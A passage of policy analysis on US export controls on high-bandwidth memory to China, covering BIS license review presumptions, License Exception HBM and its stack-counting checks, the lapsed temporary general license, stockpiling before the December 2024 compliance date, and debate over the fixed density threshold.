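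BIS presumes approval of an application to send HBM to Macau or a D:5 country if the memory is for a company with neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent in any of those places. It presumes denial of all other applications to send HBM there. Applications under the ownership requirement also face a presumption of denial, because that requirement covers only Chinese-owned companies and others from embargoed countries.

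The presumption of approval protects foreign companies that test or assemble products in China. Samsung and SK hynix, for instance, could expect a license to send their own HBM to their plants in China. They would still have to apply and wait, and BIS could attach conditions, such as keeping records of every stack.

BIS did not specify whose headquarters count when a sale involves several companies. Suppose an American-owned packaging plant in China orders HBM2E to package with a Chinese designer's processor. The plant would qualify for the presumption of approval, but the designer would end up with the memory. BIS would probably presume denial, because otherwise a Chinese designer could get all the memory it wanted by hiring a foreign-owned plant. License Exception HBM allows some such arrangements, but only for less dense memory.

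Exporters cannot use the license exceptions for processors, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), to ship bare HBM stacks, because BIS saw a risk of diversion. NAC covers less powerful AI chips and some powerful chips made for other markets, such as gaming. ACA covers the same kinds of chips in situations where BIS does not require advance notice. When BIS allows a particular processor under NAC, it knows roughly what the chip can do. It cannot be sure how a stack will be used, because a buyer could pair it with a much more powerful processor than the one described to the seller.

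Closing ACA probably made little practical difference. Companies use it mainly for shipments to countries outside D:5, and most HBM shipments to those countries need no license anyway.

### Four shipments compared

The table shows how both requirements apply to the same Korean HBM2E stack if no license exception or temporary license applies, nobody involved is on the Entity List, and nobody plans a use that BIS restricts separately.

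| Who receives the stack | License needed because of destination? | License needed because of ownership? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese chip designer in China | Yes | No (applies only outside Macau and D:5) | Presumption of denial |
| The designer's subsidiary in Singapore | No | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| A US company's plant in China | Yes | No | Presumption of approval |
| An unrelated company in Vietnam | No | No | No application needed |

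The application for the US company's plant would face the opposite presumption from the Chinese designer's, even if the two were across the street from each other. The rule treats the subsidiary in Singapore like its parent in China, although Singapore is a close US partner.

The Vietnamese company can receive the stack without a license only if it is buying for itself or for another customer outside the controls. If the seller knows that the company will forward the stack to China, BIS would treat the sale as a shipment to China. An Nvidia H200 sent to the same Vietnamese company in December 2024 would have needed a license.

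The Korean manufacturer in the running case falls under the first row, so it has to apply for a license and should expect BIS to refuse. It can't use License Exception HBM because the stack's bandwidth density is too high.

### Whether the policy still stands

The presumption of denial still appears to be in force as of December 2026. BIS has revised its chip rules several times since it created the HBM control, but its announced changes to review policy concern processors.

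In June 2026 the destination requirement for HBM and the exemption for foreign employees still had their original wording, according to eCFR's *Regional stability*, the government's online copy of § 742.6. The January 2026 policy for finished chips did not extend to bare HBM stacks. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) traces that policy to President Trump's December 2025 announcement that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the United States. Covington discusses only processors, computers and related products. The data center control of November 2026 leaves out 3A090.c, and the Bureau of Industry and Security listed no change to HBM reviews among that rule's main provisions.

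The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of the ownership requirement for processors to another section of the regulations. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided not to enforce that rule, some exporters wondered whether they could sell processors to Chinese subsidiaries abroad without a license. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) said they still needed one because the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule.

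The reasoning in that guidance also applies to HBM, which it did not cover, because BIS created the HBM ownership requirement six weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* also notes that § 744.23(a)(3)(i), which contains the HBM requirement, still applied to the less powerful class of controlled processors.

It is harder to know how BIS has applied the presumption, because the Export Control Reform Act generally keeps license applications confidential and BIS can approve an HBM sale without announcing it. BIS can also grant a license despite the presumption. Nvidia said the government assured it of H20 licenses before BIS had published any new review policy, and officials could ease the HBM control for chosen buyers in the same way. The written policy is good evidence of what an ordinary applicant should expect,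 but it doesn't show how much memory BIS has allowed through.

### HBM in US-China trade talks

In August 2025 China reportedly asked the United States to relax the HBM control as part of a trade deal. Chinese officials had raised the matter with experts in Washington before a possible summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Reuters' *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal*. The report relied on unnamed sources, and talking to experts is not a formal proposal.

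Still, the request is believable because it closely matches China's interests. According to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025), China argued that the controls made it harder for its companies to produce their own AI chips, which was BIS's stated purpose for the HBM control.

The United States then eased other restrictions. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended a rule that had extended Entity List restrictions to some companies owned by listed ones. The suspension did not affect the HBM ownership requirement, which depends on where a parent company is headquartered, not whether it is listed. The H200 announcement followed a month later. China had reportedly asked for memory for its own processors, but the United States offered finished American processors.

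US-China relations became tenser in November 2026, when BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen days after the restrictions became public. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures and the two countries had until January 10 to extend their trade truce. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said Chinese officials attributed the restrictions to divisions inside the Trump administration. That gave Beijing a reason to negotiate with the officials it considered friendlier.

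China's main leverage is its control of minerals that chipmakers need. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on December 3, 2024, the day after BIS's HBM rule took effect, and later suspended the ban. It extended the suspension after the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). China was waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce its new chip rules. The HBM control could therefore come up again in the negotiations, even though the November dispute was about data centers.

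### Bills in Congress

Some of the chip bills before Congress have little to do with bare memory. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) covered a dispute over the American subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, and two of the bills are part of that debate. The Chip Security Act is meant to make exporters verify where advanced chips are, and the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over customers who use controlled technology through the cloud.

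Both proposals suit processors better than memory. Unlike a processor, a bare HBM stack can't run software that helps to establish its location, and customers can't rent computing power from it remotely. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would be more useful for enforcing the HBM control, because its rewards could persuade an employee of a packaging company or a trader to report diverted stacks.

Congress could also write the presumption of denial into law. At present BIS can change its review policy by amending a regulation, or depart from it by approving individual applications. A statute would make the policy much harder to trade away, but also harder to correct if Chinese memory improved and the control stopped being useful.

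### Keeping or easing the presumption of denial

The main reason to keep the presumption is that memory limits how many AI chips China can make. One person told the Financial Times, as quoted by Semafor, that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes processor dies for Huawei. China's reported request supports this argument, since Beijing would have little reason to use its bargaining power on a control that did not hurt it.

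A temporary easing would also be hard to reverse. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before the December 2024 rule, and they would probably do so again if BIS began approving sales during a truce. A license for 500,000 HBM2E stacks would supply 100,000 processors with five stacks each, the number in Nvidia's A100. BIS could refuse applications again the next year, but the stacks would already be in China.

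Trading the control for a concession could also weaken its legal and diplomatic basis. BIS justified it on national security grounds and used it to stop Korean companies from making profitable sales. If the US later gave it up in exchange for gallium or a summit, the South Korean government could reasonably ask why Samsung had lost the business.

Supporters of easing can point to the same bargaining value. The United States needs Chinese minerals, and China badly wants the control removed, so trading it away may benefit the United States more than keeping it. That depends on what China offers and how long the offer lasts. A year's supply of minerals would be a bad trade for memory that could support Chinese chip production for several years.

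They can also argue that denying licenses for foreign memory helps CXMT by leaving Chinese designers with nowhere else to buy, and that sales of Korean HBM would take customers and revenue from CXMT while it is trying to catch up. This argument has some merit, but probably less than it seems, because the United States has already cut off Chinese buyers once. Companies such as Huawei therefore have good reason to support a domestic supplier even if they can buy better memory from Korea for a while.

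The case for easing the control is stronger for older memory. The presumption of denial applies equally to HBM2 and HBM4, and to Chinese AI companies and Chinese makers of network equipment. BIS could review HBM2 applications case by case, as it now does for some finished processors. The United States would lose little, because CXMT already makes second-generation HBM. For the same reason, China would gain little and would be unlikely to concede much in return.

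## The exception and temporary license for chip packaging

Some American and allied chip companies have their products packaged in China. They send processors and memory to a plant there, then take the finished chips back or sell them elsewhere. Because the memory enters China, the sender needs a license even if no Chinese company ends up with it. A flat ban would have stopped this trade. Under the license requirement, BIS presumes approval when the recipient is foreign-owned, but the sender still has to apply and wait.

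BIS therefore created two standing permissions in December 2024. License Exception HBM covers older memory and has no expiry date. A temporary general license covered every generation and was supposed to last until December 31, 2026, but seems to have disappeared from the regulations a year early. Neither permission lets the Korean manufacturer send its HBM2E stack to the Chinese designer.

### Which memory and which companies qualify

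License Exception HBM is § 740.25 of the EAR. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, which covers license exceptions, anyone who uses an exception certifies that the shipment meets all of the exception's conditions. BIS can revoke an exception without notice and can order a shipment back while it is in transit.

The memory must have a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter, because BIS considered anything denser too sensitive. First-generation HBM and most HBM2 qualify. The fastest HBM2 may be slightly over the limit, and HBM2E, at 4.2, is well over. An HBM2E stack sold in its own package, 12 mm on a side, would have a density of 3.2 and technically qualify, but the plant would probably have to remove the package before using the stack.

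The company that ships the memory must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, which includes South Korea, and its ultimate parent can't be in Macau or a D:5 country. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron meet this condition. A Taiwanese company doesn't, because Taiwan is in a different group of partners, A:6.

If the memory is going to China, the designer of the finished chip must buy it directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that sales through distributors carry a greater risk of diversion. It wanted the exporter to know who the designer was, and it wanted the finished chips to go to that designer. The condition excludes arrangements where the packaging company buys the memory and bills the designer for the finished product. It also excludes a memory maker that only wants to test its own stacks at a plant in China, because there is no finished chip and no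 designer to buy the memory.

The designer can be Chinese, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, the current text of § 740.25, requires only that the designer is "not otherwise prohibited from receipt of the item". That phrase most naturally refers to other bans, such as the Entity List. If it also covered the HBM license requirement, the exception would be circular, since its purpose is to lift that requirement. The bureau also lists License Exception HBM among the few exceptions open to companies headquartered in China, wherever they are located.

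The exception is therefore more lenient toward a Chinese designer than the normal review policy. If the Korean manufacturer applied for a license to send the designer HBM2, BIS would presume denial, but under the exception the same memory can go to a packaging plant without an application. This fits what officials told CSIS about letting HBM2 sales continue under strict checks.

A designer that is not on the Entity List may still belong to a company that is. The Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended its rule extending Entity List restrictions to such subsidiaries. The late-November 2026 text of its general orders shows that it has extended the pause on a related provision until January 10, 2027. If the suspension of the subsidiary rule ends, fewer Chinese designers will qualify.

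### Two routes through a packaging plant

The exporter must ship the memory directly to the packaging site. The site's ownership, not its location, then determines what happens to the finished chips.

| | Site with US or allied headquarters | Any other site |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Headquarters in the US, A:5 or A:6, and no ultimate parent in Macau or D:5 | All other companies, including Chinese ones |
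| Path of the finished chips | Straight to the designer | Back to the company that shipped the memory, then to the designer |
| Check on the memory | The site confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the designer | The company that shipped the memory counts the stacks in the returned chips |
| Limit on the finished chips | Thresholds in 3A090, unless the temporary license allowed the packaging | Thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b |

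*New BIS License Type C71* (2024), a notice on how to file shipments under the exception, explains that returning the chips lets the exporter confirm that nobody has diverted the memory. It describes the sites that can skip this step as having a lower risk of diversion.

If the Chinese designer gives up on HBM2E and orders HBM2 instead, an American-owned packaging plant in China can deliver the finished chips directly to the designer, but a Chinese-owned plant must first send them to the manufacturer in Korea, which counts the stacks and sends the chips back to China. The designer would have to do the same with chips it packaged in its own plant.

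BIS left some details unclear. An allied site must send its written confirmation to "the producer of the chips", which could mean the memory maker or the company that made the processor. The memory maker makes more sense because it usually relies on the exception. The text also refers to the thresholds in 3A090 as a whole for allied sites, but only to those in paragraphs a and b for other sites. In its explanation, BIS mentions only a and b as its concern, so it probably meant the limits to be the same.

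The limits keep the memory out of powerful AI processors but allow it in some weaker ones that can still do AI work. Nvidia's V100, an AI processor from 2017, has four HBM2 stacks, each with a bandwidth of 225 GB/s and a memory bandwidth density of 2.4. Its TPP is 2,000 and its performance density is about 2.5, so it falls outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. A Chinese company with a comparable design could get memory for it under the exception. Such a chip would have about one-eighth the computing power of an H200.

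### Distributors, intermediaries and advanced plants

An exporter cannot use License Exception HBM to ship to a distributor. Nor can it use the exception to ship to an intermediate consignee, a company that receives the goods on their way to the final recipient, unless the packaging site hired that company for freight forwarding or customs clearance. If the Korean manufacturer names its own freight forwarder as an intermediate consignee, the shipment does not qualify, even if the forwarder is reputable.

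The exception also excludes packaging at any facility that produces advanced-node chips in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Otherwise, a company that makes advanced processors could receive memory where it would be easiest to divert.

This restriction has no exemption for foreign owners. A Korean company could not use the exception to package HBM2 at its own plant in China if that plant also made advanced DRAM. A plant that makes HBM dies would probably be excluded too, because of the number of through-silicon vias in each die.

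### Counting the stacks

Suppose the Korean manufacturer sends 10,000 HBM2 stacks to a Chinese-owned plant, which is supposed to mount four on each processor. The plant should return 2,500 finished chips. It returns 2,470, which contain 9,880 stacks:

(10,000 − 9,880) ÷ 10,000 = 1.2%

A discrepancy of more than 1 percent is a red flag. Until the manufacturer resolves the red flag, it may not forward the finished chips to the designer or send more HBM under the exception to either the designer or the plant. If it can't resolve the red flag, it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding the discrepancy. The report must give the shipment date, the quantities sent and returned, the designer or consignee, the plant's name and address, the end use, and what the manufacturer has done or plans to do about the discrepancy.

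Sending the report does not clearly allow shipments to resume. The regulation requires the manufacturer to resolve the red flag before shipping again, and it has no provision for a report to lift that requirement. A manufacturer that has reported an unexplained shortfall would be wise to wait for an answer from BIS.

Ordinary packaging failures could trigger the rule. A plant that spoils 26 of 2,500 chips loses 104 stacks, or 1.04 percent, even if it diverts none. Sending back the scrap would not correct the total, because only stacks in "finished" chips count, but it would be good evidence for resolving the red flag. A sensible contract would therefore require the plant to keep every failed part.

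The regulation is less clear about smaller discrepancies. One paragraph requires the manufacturer to confirm that the number of stacks returned "matches" the number sent, while another treats a discrepancy as a red flag only above 1 percent. BIS presumably meant to tolerate small differences, but a careful exporter would still record the reason for each one. The regulation also doesn't specify whether to calculate the discrepancy for each shipment or over a longer period. A plant that kept 90 stacks from each shipment of 10,000 would stay under 1 percent every time, but after 100 shipments it would have 9,000 stacks, enough for 2,250 processors like the V100.

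The count is good at detecting large or careless diversion. It can also detect a surplus, which might mean the plant had mixed in memory from another source. Because it measures only quantity, it would miss a plant that kept working stacks and mounted the same number of defective or slower ones in their place. Checking serial numbers or testing the returned chips would probably expose the swap, but the exception requires neither. The count also can't show what the designer does with the chips after receiving them.

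For sites with US or allied headquarters, the exporter does not have to do a count, and the 1 percent rule does not apply. The written confirmation is the main safeguard, so this route depends on the packaging company being honest and keeping good records. Companies on either route must keep their confirmations and give BIS a copy if it asks.

### The temporary general license

The temporary general license was part of General Order No. 4, which is in a supplement to part 736 of the EAR. BIS had already used the order to ease the transition to its controls on processors and chipmaking equipment. In December 2024, BIS added HBM to the order to give companies time to adjust. The license had no density ceiling, so it could cover HBM2E, HBM3E and even HBM4.

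A company with a plant in China could use the temporary license to receive memory for assembly, integration, inspection, testing, quality assurance or distribution, as long as its headquarters and ultimate parent were outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The final user could not be Chinese-owned or located in a country for which advanced processors needed a license. An American company could have mounted HBM3E on AI processors at its plant in China and sold them to a data center in Texas.

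BIS relaxed the condition on the final user if the memory went into a product of no particular concern for AI, such as some consumer electronics. Customers in any country could use the product unless it was one of the advanced chips, computers or related goods listed in the order. Any later sale still had to comply with the other export rules.

The wording of this allowance was broader than BIS's explanation. The order required a shipment to meet "either" the general conditions or the allowance for less sensitive products. Read literally, this would have let a Chinese-owned plant receive HBM4 and build it into a weak processor, because weak processors were not on the list. BIS explained the allowance as changing only the restriction on final use, which would leave the ownership condition in place. *Revision BIS License Type C65* (2024), the filing notice for the license, also describes it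 as a permission for companies headquartered outside China. The narrower reading is more convincing, but an exporter could have defended the broader one from the text alone.

At least in the December 2024 version, the license also had a more basic drafting problem. As written, it lifted only the requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii), which does not cover HBM. The order did not mention the requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(i)(B), which does cover HBM, so read literally, the license did nothing for HBM.

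This must have been a mistake, because BIS added HBM to the license by name and announced a filing code for it. BIS amended the general orders again in January 2025 and may have corrected the reference then. The filing notice also lists software and technology for HBM as eligible, while the December order lists only the memory.

### When the temporary license ended

In its explanation of the December 2024 rule, BIS says in the same sentence that the license is valid for HBM for one year and that it lasts until December 31, 2026. These conflict, because companies had to comply with the HBM control from December 31, 2024, two years before the license expires. The regulation gives only the expiration date, which ArentFox Schiff and the filing notice also give. BIS most likely carried the one-year wording over by mistake from another part of the license, which it had extended by "one additional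 year" to the same date.

But the license apparently did not last until the end of 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, which shows the regulations as of April 15, 2026, marks the whole paragraph that contained the license as reserved, meaning it is empty, and it was still empty in late November.

The probable cause is an instruction that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in October 2023. BIS expected the license to expire at the end of 2025, so its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) ordered that the paragraph be removed on January 1, 2026. A companion BIS rule on processors set the same end date for its own changes to the supplement.

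In December 2024 BIS changed the expiry dates in the paragraph but apparently did not cancel the paragraph's scheduled removal. The amendment history in the April text lists no change from 2026, as one would expect if the old removal instruction had taken effect. The license therefore seems to have covered HBM for about a year after all, probably by accident.

An exporter could argue that the later and more specific date should override the 2023 instruction, and this argument has some force because BIS plainly wanted the license to continue. But the instruction was a valid part of a published rule, and a company using the license during 2026 would be relying on a paragraph that is no longer in the regulations. Even if the argument succeeded, the license would end on December 31, 2026, and the late-November text shows no extension.

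The removal also narrowed License Exception HBM. Originally, sites with US or allied headquarters could use the exception for chips above the 3A090 thresholds if the temporary license allowed the packaging. The clause that allowed this now refers to an empty paragraph, so a company can't safely use the exception for HBM2 that will go into a chip covered by 3A090.a or 3A090.b.

### What remains for HBM2E and newer memory

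As of December 2026, companies appear to have no standing permission to send HBM2E or newer memory to China for packaging. A few general exceptions, such as those for replacement parts and US government use, still cover HBM but do not suit regular production. An American company that wants to mount HBM3E at its own plant in China therefore needs a license, and BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of approval.

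BIS let the part of the temporary license that covered processors expire at the end of 2025 because the companies concerned had obtained new licenses or joined its validated end-user program, which approves particular plants in advance. Some may already have similar approvals for memory, but BIS keeps license applications confidential.

The Korean manufacturer probably lost nothing when the temporary license ended. On the better reading of the rule, the license never covered its sales to this buyer, because the buyer was headquartered in China.

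Little public evidence shows how much exporters have used License Exception HBM. BIS expected about ten notifications a year, but exporters have to report only discrepancies they can't resolve, so that figure is not an estimate of shipments. Demand is probably modest, since HBM2 dates from 2016 and CXMT makes comparable memory.

Exporters in the United States must enter the code C71 when they file a shipment under the exception, so the government can count those shipments. The filings are exempt from public disclosure. A stack shipped directly from Korea to China does not need a filing because it is not a US export, so BIS may not know how much Korean memory moves under the exception unless it asks the companies for their records.

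## Judging the design: advance notice and a fixed threshold

The HBM control took effect on December 2, 2024, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not require exporters to comply until December 31. Until then, the Korean manufacturer could have shipped its HBM2E stack to the Chinese designer without a license. By one estimate, Samsung sent seven million stacks to China in those four weeks.

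BIS also wrote the density limit as a fixed number, 2 GB/s per square millimeter. At the time, the best memory China could make was HBM2. By late 2026 CXMT was preparing to produce HBM3E, which has about five times the density the limit allows.

### Nine months of warning

By early 2024, American commentators were calling HBM a logical next target for export controls. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment to make HBM that February, according to CSIS.

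The government's own plans became public in stages. AJOT's *US weighs more limits on China’s access to chips needed for AI*, a Bloomberg report from June 2024, described early-stage talks about limiting HBM exports. At the end of July, *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China’s access to AI memory chips* (2024) reported that the planned rule would cover HBM2 and anything newer, stop all three manufacturers from supplying Chinese companies, and probably come out in late August. Chinese buyers then knew which memory to order and roughly how long they had to order it.

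In early August, Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reported in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* that Huawei, Baidu and some start-ups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM and had already been buying more of it since early that year. Tencent and satellite manufacturers were buying it too.

The August date then slipped to December. *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* (Hawkins, 2024) described months of deliberation, negotiations with Japan and the Netherlands, and lobbying by American toolmakers. Over the summer, US officials had threatened to restrict foreign companies' equipment sales directly unless their governments acted. They wanted the allies to take that threat seriously, so they could hardly keep the package secret.

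Grunewald and Akula count nine months of signals before the rule came out. BIS also had a precedent to learn from. CSIS points out that Huawei had built up several years' supply of important US chips before restrictions tightened in 2020.

### Where the stockpile figures come from

Grunewald and Akula write that Chinese companies stockpiled 7 million Samsung stacks in the month before the deadline, and that Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled 6 million more from Samsung. The figures trace back to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis. The original breakdown is slightly different:

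| Supply to China | Stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Directly from Samsung, between the announcement and the deadline | 7.0 |
| Directly from Samsung, at other times | 4.4 |
| From other suppliers or by other routes | 1.6 |
| Total | 13.0 |

The 6 million is therefore the sum of 4.4 million and 1.6 million, and Samsung did not supply all of it directly. Some of the 1.6 million may also have arrived after the deadline, since Patel and colleagues describe Samsung memory later reaching China inside non-functional chips. Both accounts give a total of 13 million, but "6 million before the last month" is probably a little too high.

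The figure of 7 million stacks for the last month is also uncertain. In the same passage, Patel and colleagues write that Samsung exported as much as possible "in that one quarter", so the 7 million might include deliveries from October and November. If each stack had eight DRAM dies of 110 mm², Samsung would have needed at least 87,000 wafers to make 7 million stacks, even with no defects. That is more than a third of the wafers CXMT can process in a month for all its DRAM. Samsung could have shipped from inventory, but 7 million stacks is a lot for four weeks.

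No independent count exists to check this against. The people who told Reuters about the stockpiling in August 2024 said its volume was hard to estimate. SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, argues that no HBM should go to China. It also wrongly describes the rule as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E. According to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates AI chip production, most of the Samsung stockpile was HBM2E, which Chinese companies would have had little reason to rush to buy if the rule had not covered it.

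The stockpile was large, even with a generous allowance for error. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million processors. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 653,000 of them in 2025. Those would need 5.2 million stacks, which the last month's deliveries alone would have covered.

The notice period explains only part of this. Huawei was already on the Entity List with a designation that can bring foreign-made memory under US law, and Patel and colleagues report that Samsung's Chinese customers passed the stacks on to Huawei. A seller who knew or had reason to know that the stacks were going to Huawei may have needed a license even in November. A shorter notice period would not have fixed weak checks on who was really buying.

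### Whether the delay was worth it

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, gave the main argument for moving slowly. In remarks that CSIS quotes, she said she had to make sure China could not buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe, so the United States had to work with those governments.

This is a good argument for equipment, where Japanese and Dutch companies compete directly with American ones. It is much weaker for memory, because US law already reached Korean stacks and BIS did not need South Korea's consent. The HBM control was late because BIS had put it in the same package as the equipment controls.

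BIS could have issued the memory control separately in the summer. That would have hurt diplomacy with South Korea, which the US was asking to adopt its own equipment controls. But the extra months of diplomacy don't seem to have achieved much. Hawkins reported in November that Japan and the Netherlands had shown little interest in aligning with an administration about to leave office.

The other argument for notice is that exporters need time to classify their products, trace customers' parent companies and decide what to do about existing orders. For HBM this should not have taken long, because three companies make almost all of it and they know the speed and size of every stack they sell. BIS had also written the temporary general license for companies outside China that use Chinese packaging plants, the businesses with the most complicated adjustments to make. The four-week delay therefore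 mostly protected sales to Chinese customers.

BIS required compliance with the new red flags from December 2, the day the rule took effect. It could have set the same date for HBM and exempted only shipments already on their way.

Requiring immediate compliance might not have kept all 7 million stacks out of China, because buyers who expected no grace period would have ordered more in the autumn. Still, more than half of the estimated stockpile arrived after the rule was public, which suggests that the formal delay did at least as much damage as the leaks. The delay was also easier to avoid, because BIS set the compliance date but could not control what officials told reporters.

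CSIS predicted in December 2024 that the delay would significantly hurt the controls, though it acknowledged that stockpiling reduces the harm to American sellers as well as to their Chinese customers. Grunewald and Akula go further and would issue future controls with minimal warning, even without full allied approval. Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that studies how to make chip controls more effective. Their approach is probably right for a product that US law already reaches wherever it is made, but acting without the allies on equipment could just shift sales to foreign toolmakers.

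### What industry asked for

Six trade groups made nearly the opposite complaint in a January 2025 letter to President Biden. NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025) objected that BIS was issuing complicated rules without consulting companies and that the December rule had taken effect immediately, while the comment period was still open. The signatories included the Semiconductor Industry Association, the equipment makers' group SEMI and the National Association of Manufacturers, whose members sell abroad.

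The letter also warned that BIS was about to control HBM more strictly without considering the effect on American companies. The January rule did not change the density limit for finished stacks, but it widened the definition of an advanced DRAM plant.

The losses from the HBM control fell mainly on Samsung, and American companies had less at stake than the letter implies. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China after Beijing banned its memory from critical infrastructure in 2023. CSIS notes that the control even helps Nvidia, because it deprives Nvidia's Chinese competitors of memory.

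The trade groups' procedural complaint has more merit. BIS made several drafting errors in the December rule, such as confusing gigabits with gigabytes. An engineer at a memory company would probably have caught that quickly. But agencies usually get such advice by publishing a proposed rule and waiting for comments, which would have given Chinese companies another few months to buy.

BIS instead asked for comments after the control was in place, and extended the deadline from January 31 to March 14, 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The docket listed 13 comments the day after it closed (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), few for a rule that also rewrote the equipment controls. BIS can use comments at that stage to correct a definition, but not to recover memory that has already shipped.

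The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose industry earns about 70 percent of its revenue from overseas customers, has asked the Commerce Department to revive an export advisory committee and update the membership of its technical advisory committees. The department might catch drafting errors without a public announcement by consulting a few engineers confidentially. But the people who understand HBM best tend to work for companies that sell it, and a company that learns about a control early has a strong incentive to ship faster.

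The association also wants the department to check whether past controls met their goals and whether foreign customers are redesigning their products to avoid American technology. Such a review of the HBM control would be worthwhile, whatever one expects it to find.

In Congress, the complaint was that BIS had done too little. John Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which favors tighter controls. In a December 4 letter to Raimondo, Moolenaar (2024) welcomed the HBM control but objected that BIS had taken no action against CXMT. He did not mention the compliance date, although it was still almost four weeks away.

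### Chinese HBM in late 2026

The importance of leaving CXMT off the Entity List depends on how quickly the company can replace Korean memory. Until recently, it seemed that CXMT could do so only slowly. In late 2025, ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* put the three leading manufacturers more than two generations ahead of CXMT, which was then at HBM2.

By August 2026 CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people familiar with the plan. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) relays Reuters' details that the company would start within two months, with 20 to 30 percent of its chips working, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. At those yields, CXMT would have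 to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK hynix to get the same number of working ones.

A company would not normally start production at yields this low. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the decision to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on equipment imports. The decision is therefore evidence both that CXMT is catching up and that Chinese chip designers badly need memory.

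Estimates of China's total HBM output in 2026 vary widely. Patel and colleagues forecast about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Grunewald and Akula's best guess was 7 million "dies", enough for about 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each. Their arithmetic works only if they meant stacks, since 7 million divided by eight, with 70 percent of packages working, gives 612,500 chips. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, could together supply about 240,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT processors, which is closer to Patel and colleagues' forecast.

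### Whether the limit should follow China's progress

Because the limit is fixed, manufacturers can't avoid the control by making better HBM. But BIS has no mechanism to adjust the limit as Chinese memory improves.

Grunewald and Akula argue that controls should track the best chips and tools China can realistically make in large quantities, with regular audits of its capabilities. Their aims include keeping American companies in the market and denying China anything much better than its own products. They do not propose a new density limit, but the table uses the densities calculated earlier to show what different limits would release from control.

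| Limit (GB/s/mm²) | Newest HBM below the limit | Chinese production of that generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (current) | None | n/a |
| 3.5 | HBM2 | In production by early 2026 |
| 5 | HBM2E | CXMT reportedly skipping a generation |
| 8 | HBM3 | Most of China's expected 2026 output, according to Grunewald and Akula |
| 11 | HBM3E | Small quantities since August 2026 |

If BIS based the limit on CXMT's most advanced product, the limit would now have to be about 11. Samsung could then sell Chinese companies unlimited HBM3E, the generation of memory that Nvidia uses in the H200. If BIS instead based the limit on what CXMT mass-produces, the limit might be 3.5 or 8, depending on whose production estimate BIS believed.

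The case for raising the limit is unconvincing because in 2026 most Chinese designers who lost access to Korean HBM could not order the equivalent from CXMT. The argument is that banning memory that China already makes costs Samsung money and irritates South Korea without depriving China of much, and that a higher limit would spare BIS from policing old products.

The experience with HBM2E is a strong argument for keeping the limit at 2. That memory was already old when Chinese companies stockpiled it, yet Huawei used it in the 910C, its most capable AI chip of 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that without export controls Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, compared with 300,000 under the controls. Those numbers depend on optimistic assumptions about Chinese logic production, but they show that old memory is still useful if a company can get enough of it, so raising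 the limit to 5 would remove much of the control's effect.

A moving limit would also be easy to manipulate. If a small production run were enough to raise it, CXMT could announce one and open the Chinese market to far larger Korean shipments. CXMT might not want the competition, but Huawei and the Chinese government probably would. Basing the limit on the volume of Chinese output would avoid this, but BIS would have to measure that output, and outside estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of more than three.

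BIS could respond more safely to Chinese progress by leaving the classification limit at 2 and adjusting the conditions for a sale. License Exception HBM already has its own density ceiling of 3.3. If CXMT began making large amounts of memory comparable to HBM2E, BIS could raise that ceiling to 5. Korean manufacturers could then supply HBM2E for weaker processors, while sales for powerful ones would still need a license. BIS also wouldn't need to keep the change secret beforehand, because buyers gain nothing by stockpiling before a restriction eases.

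### Limits on capacity or on the number of stacks

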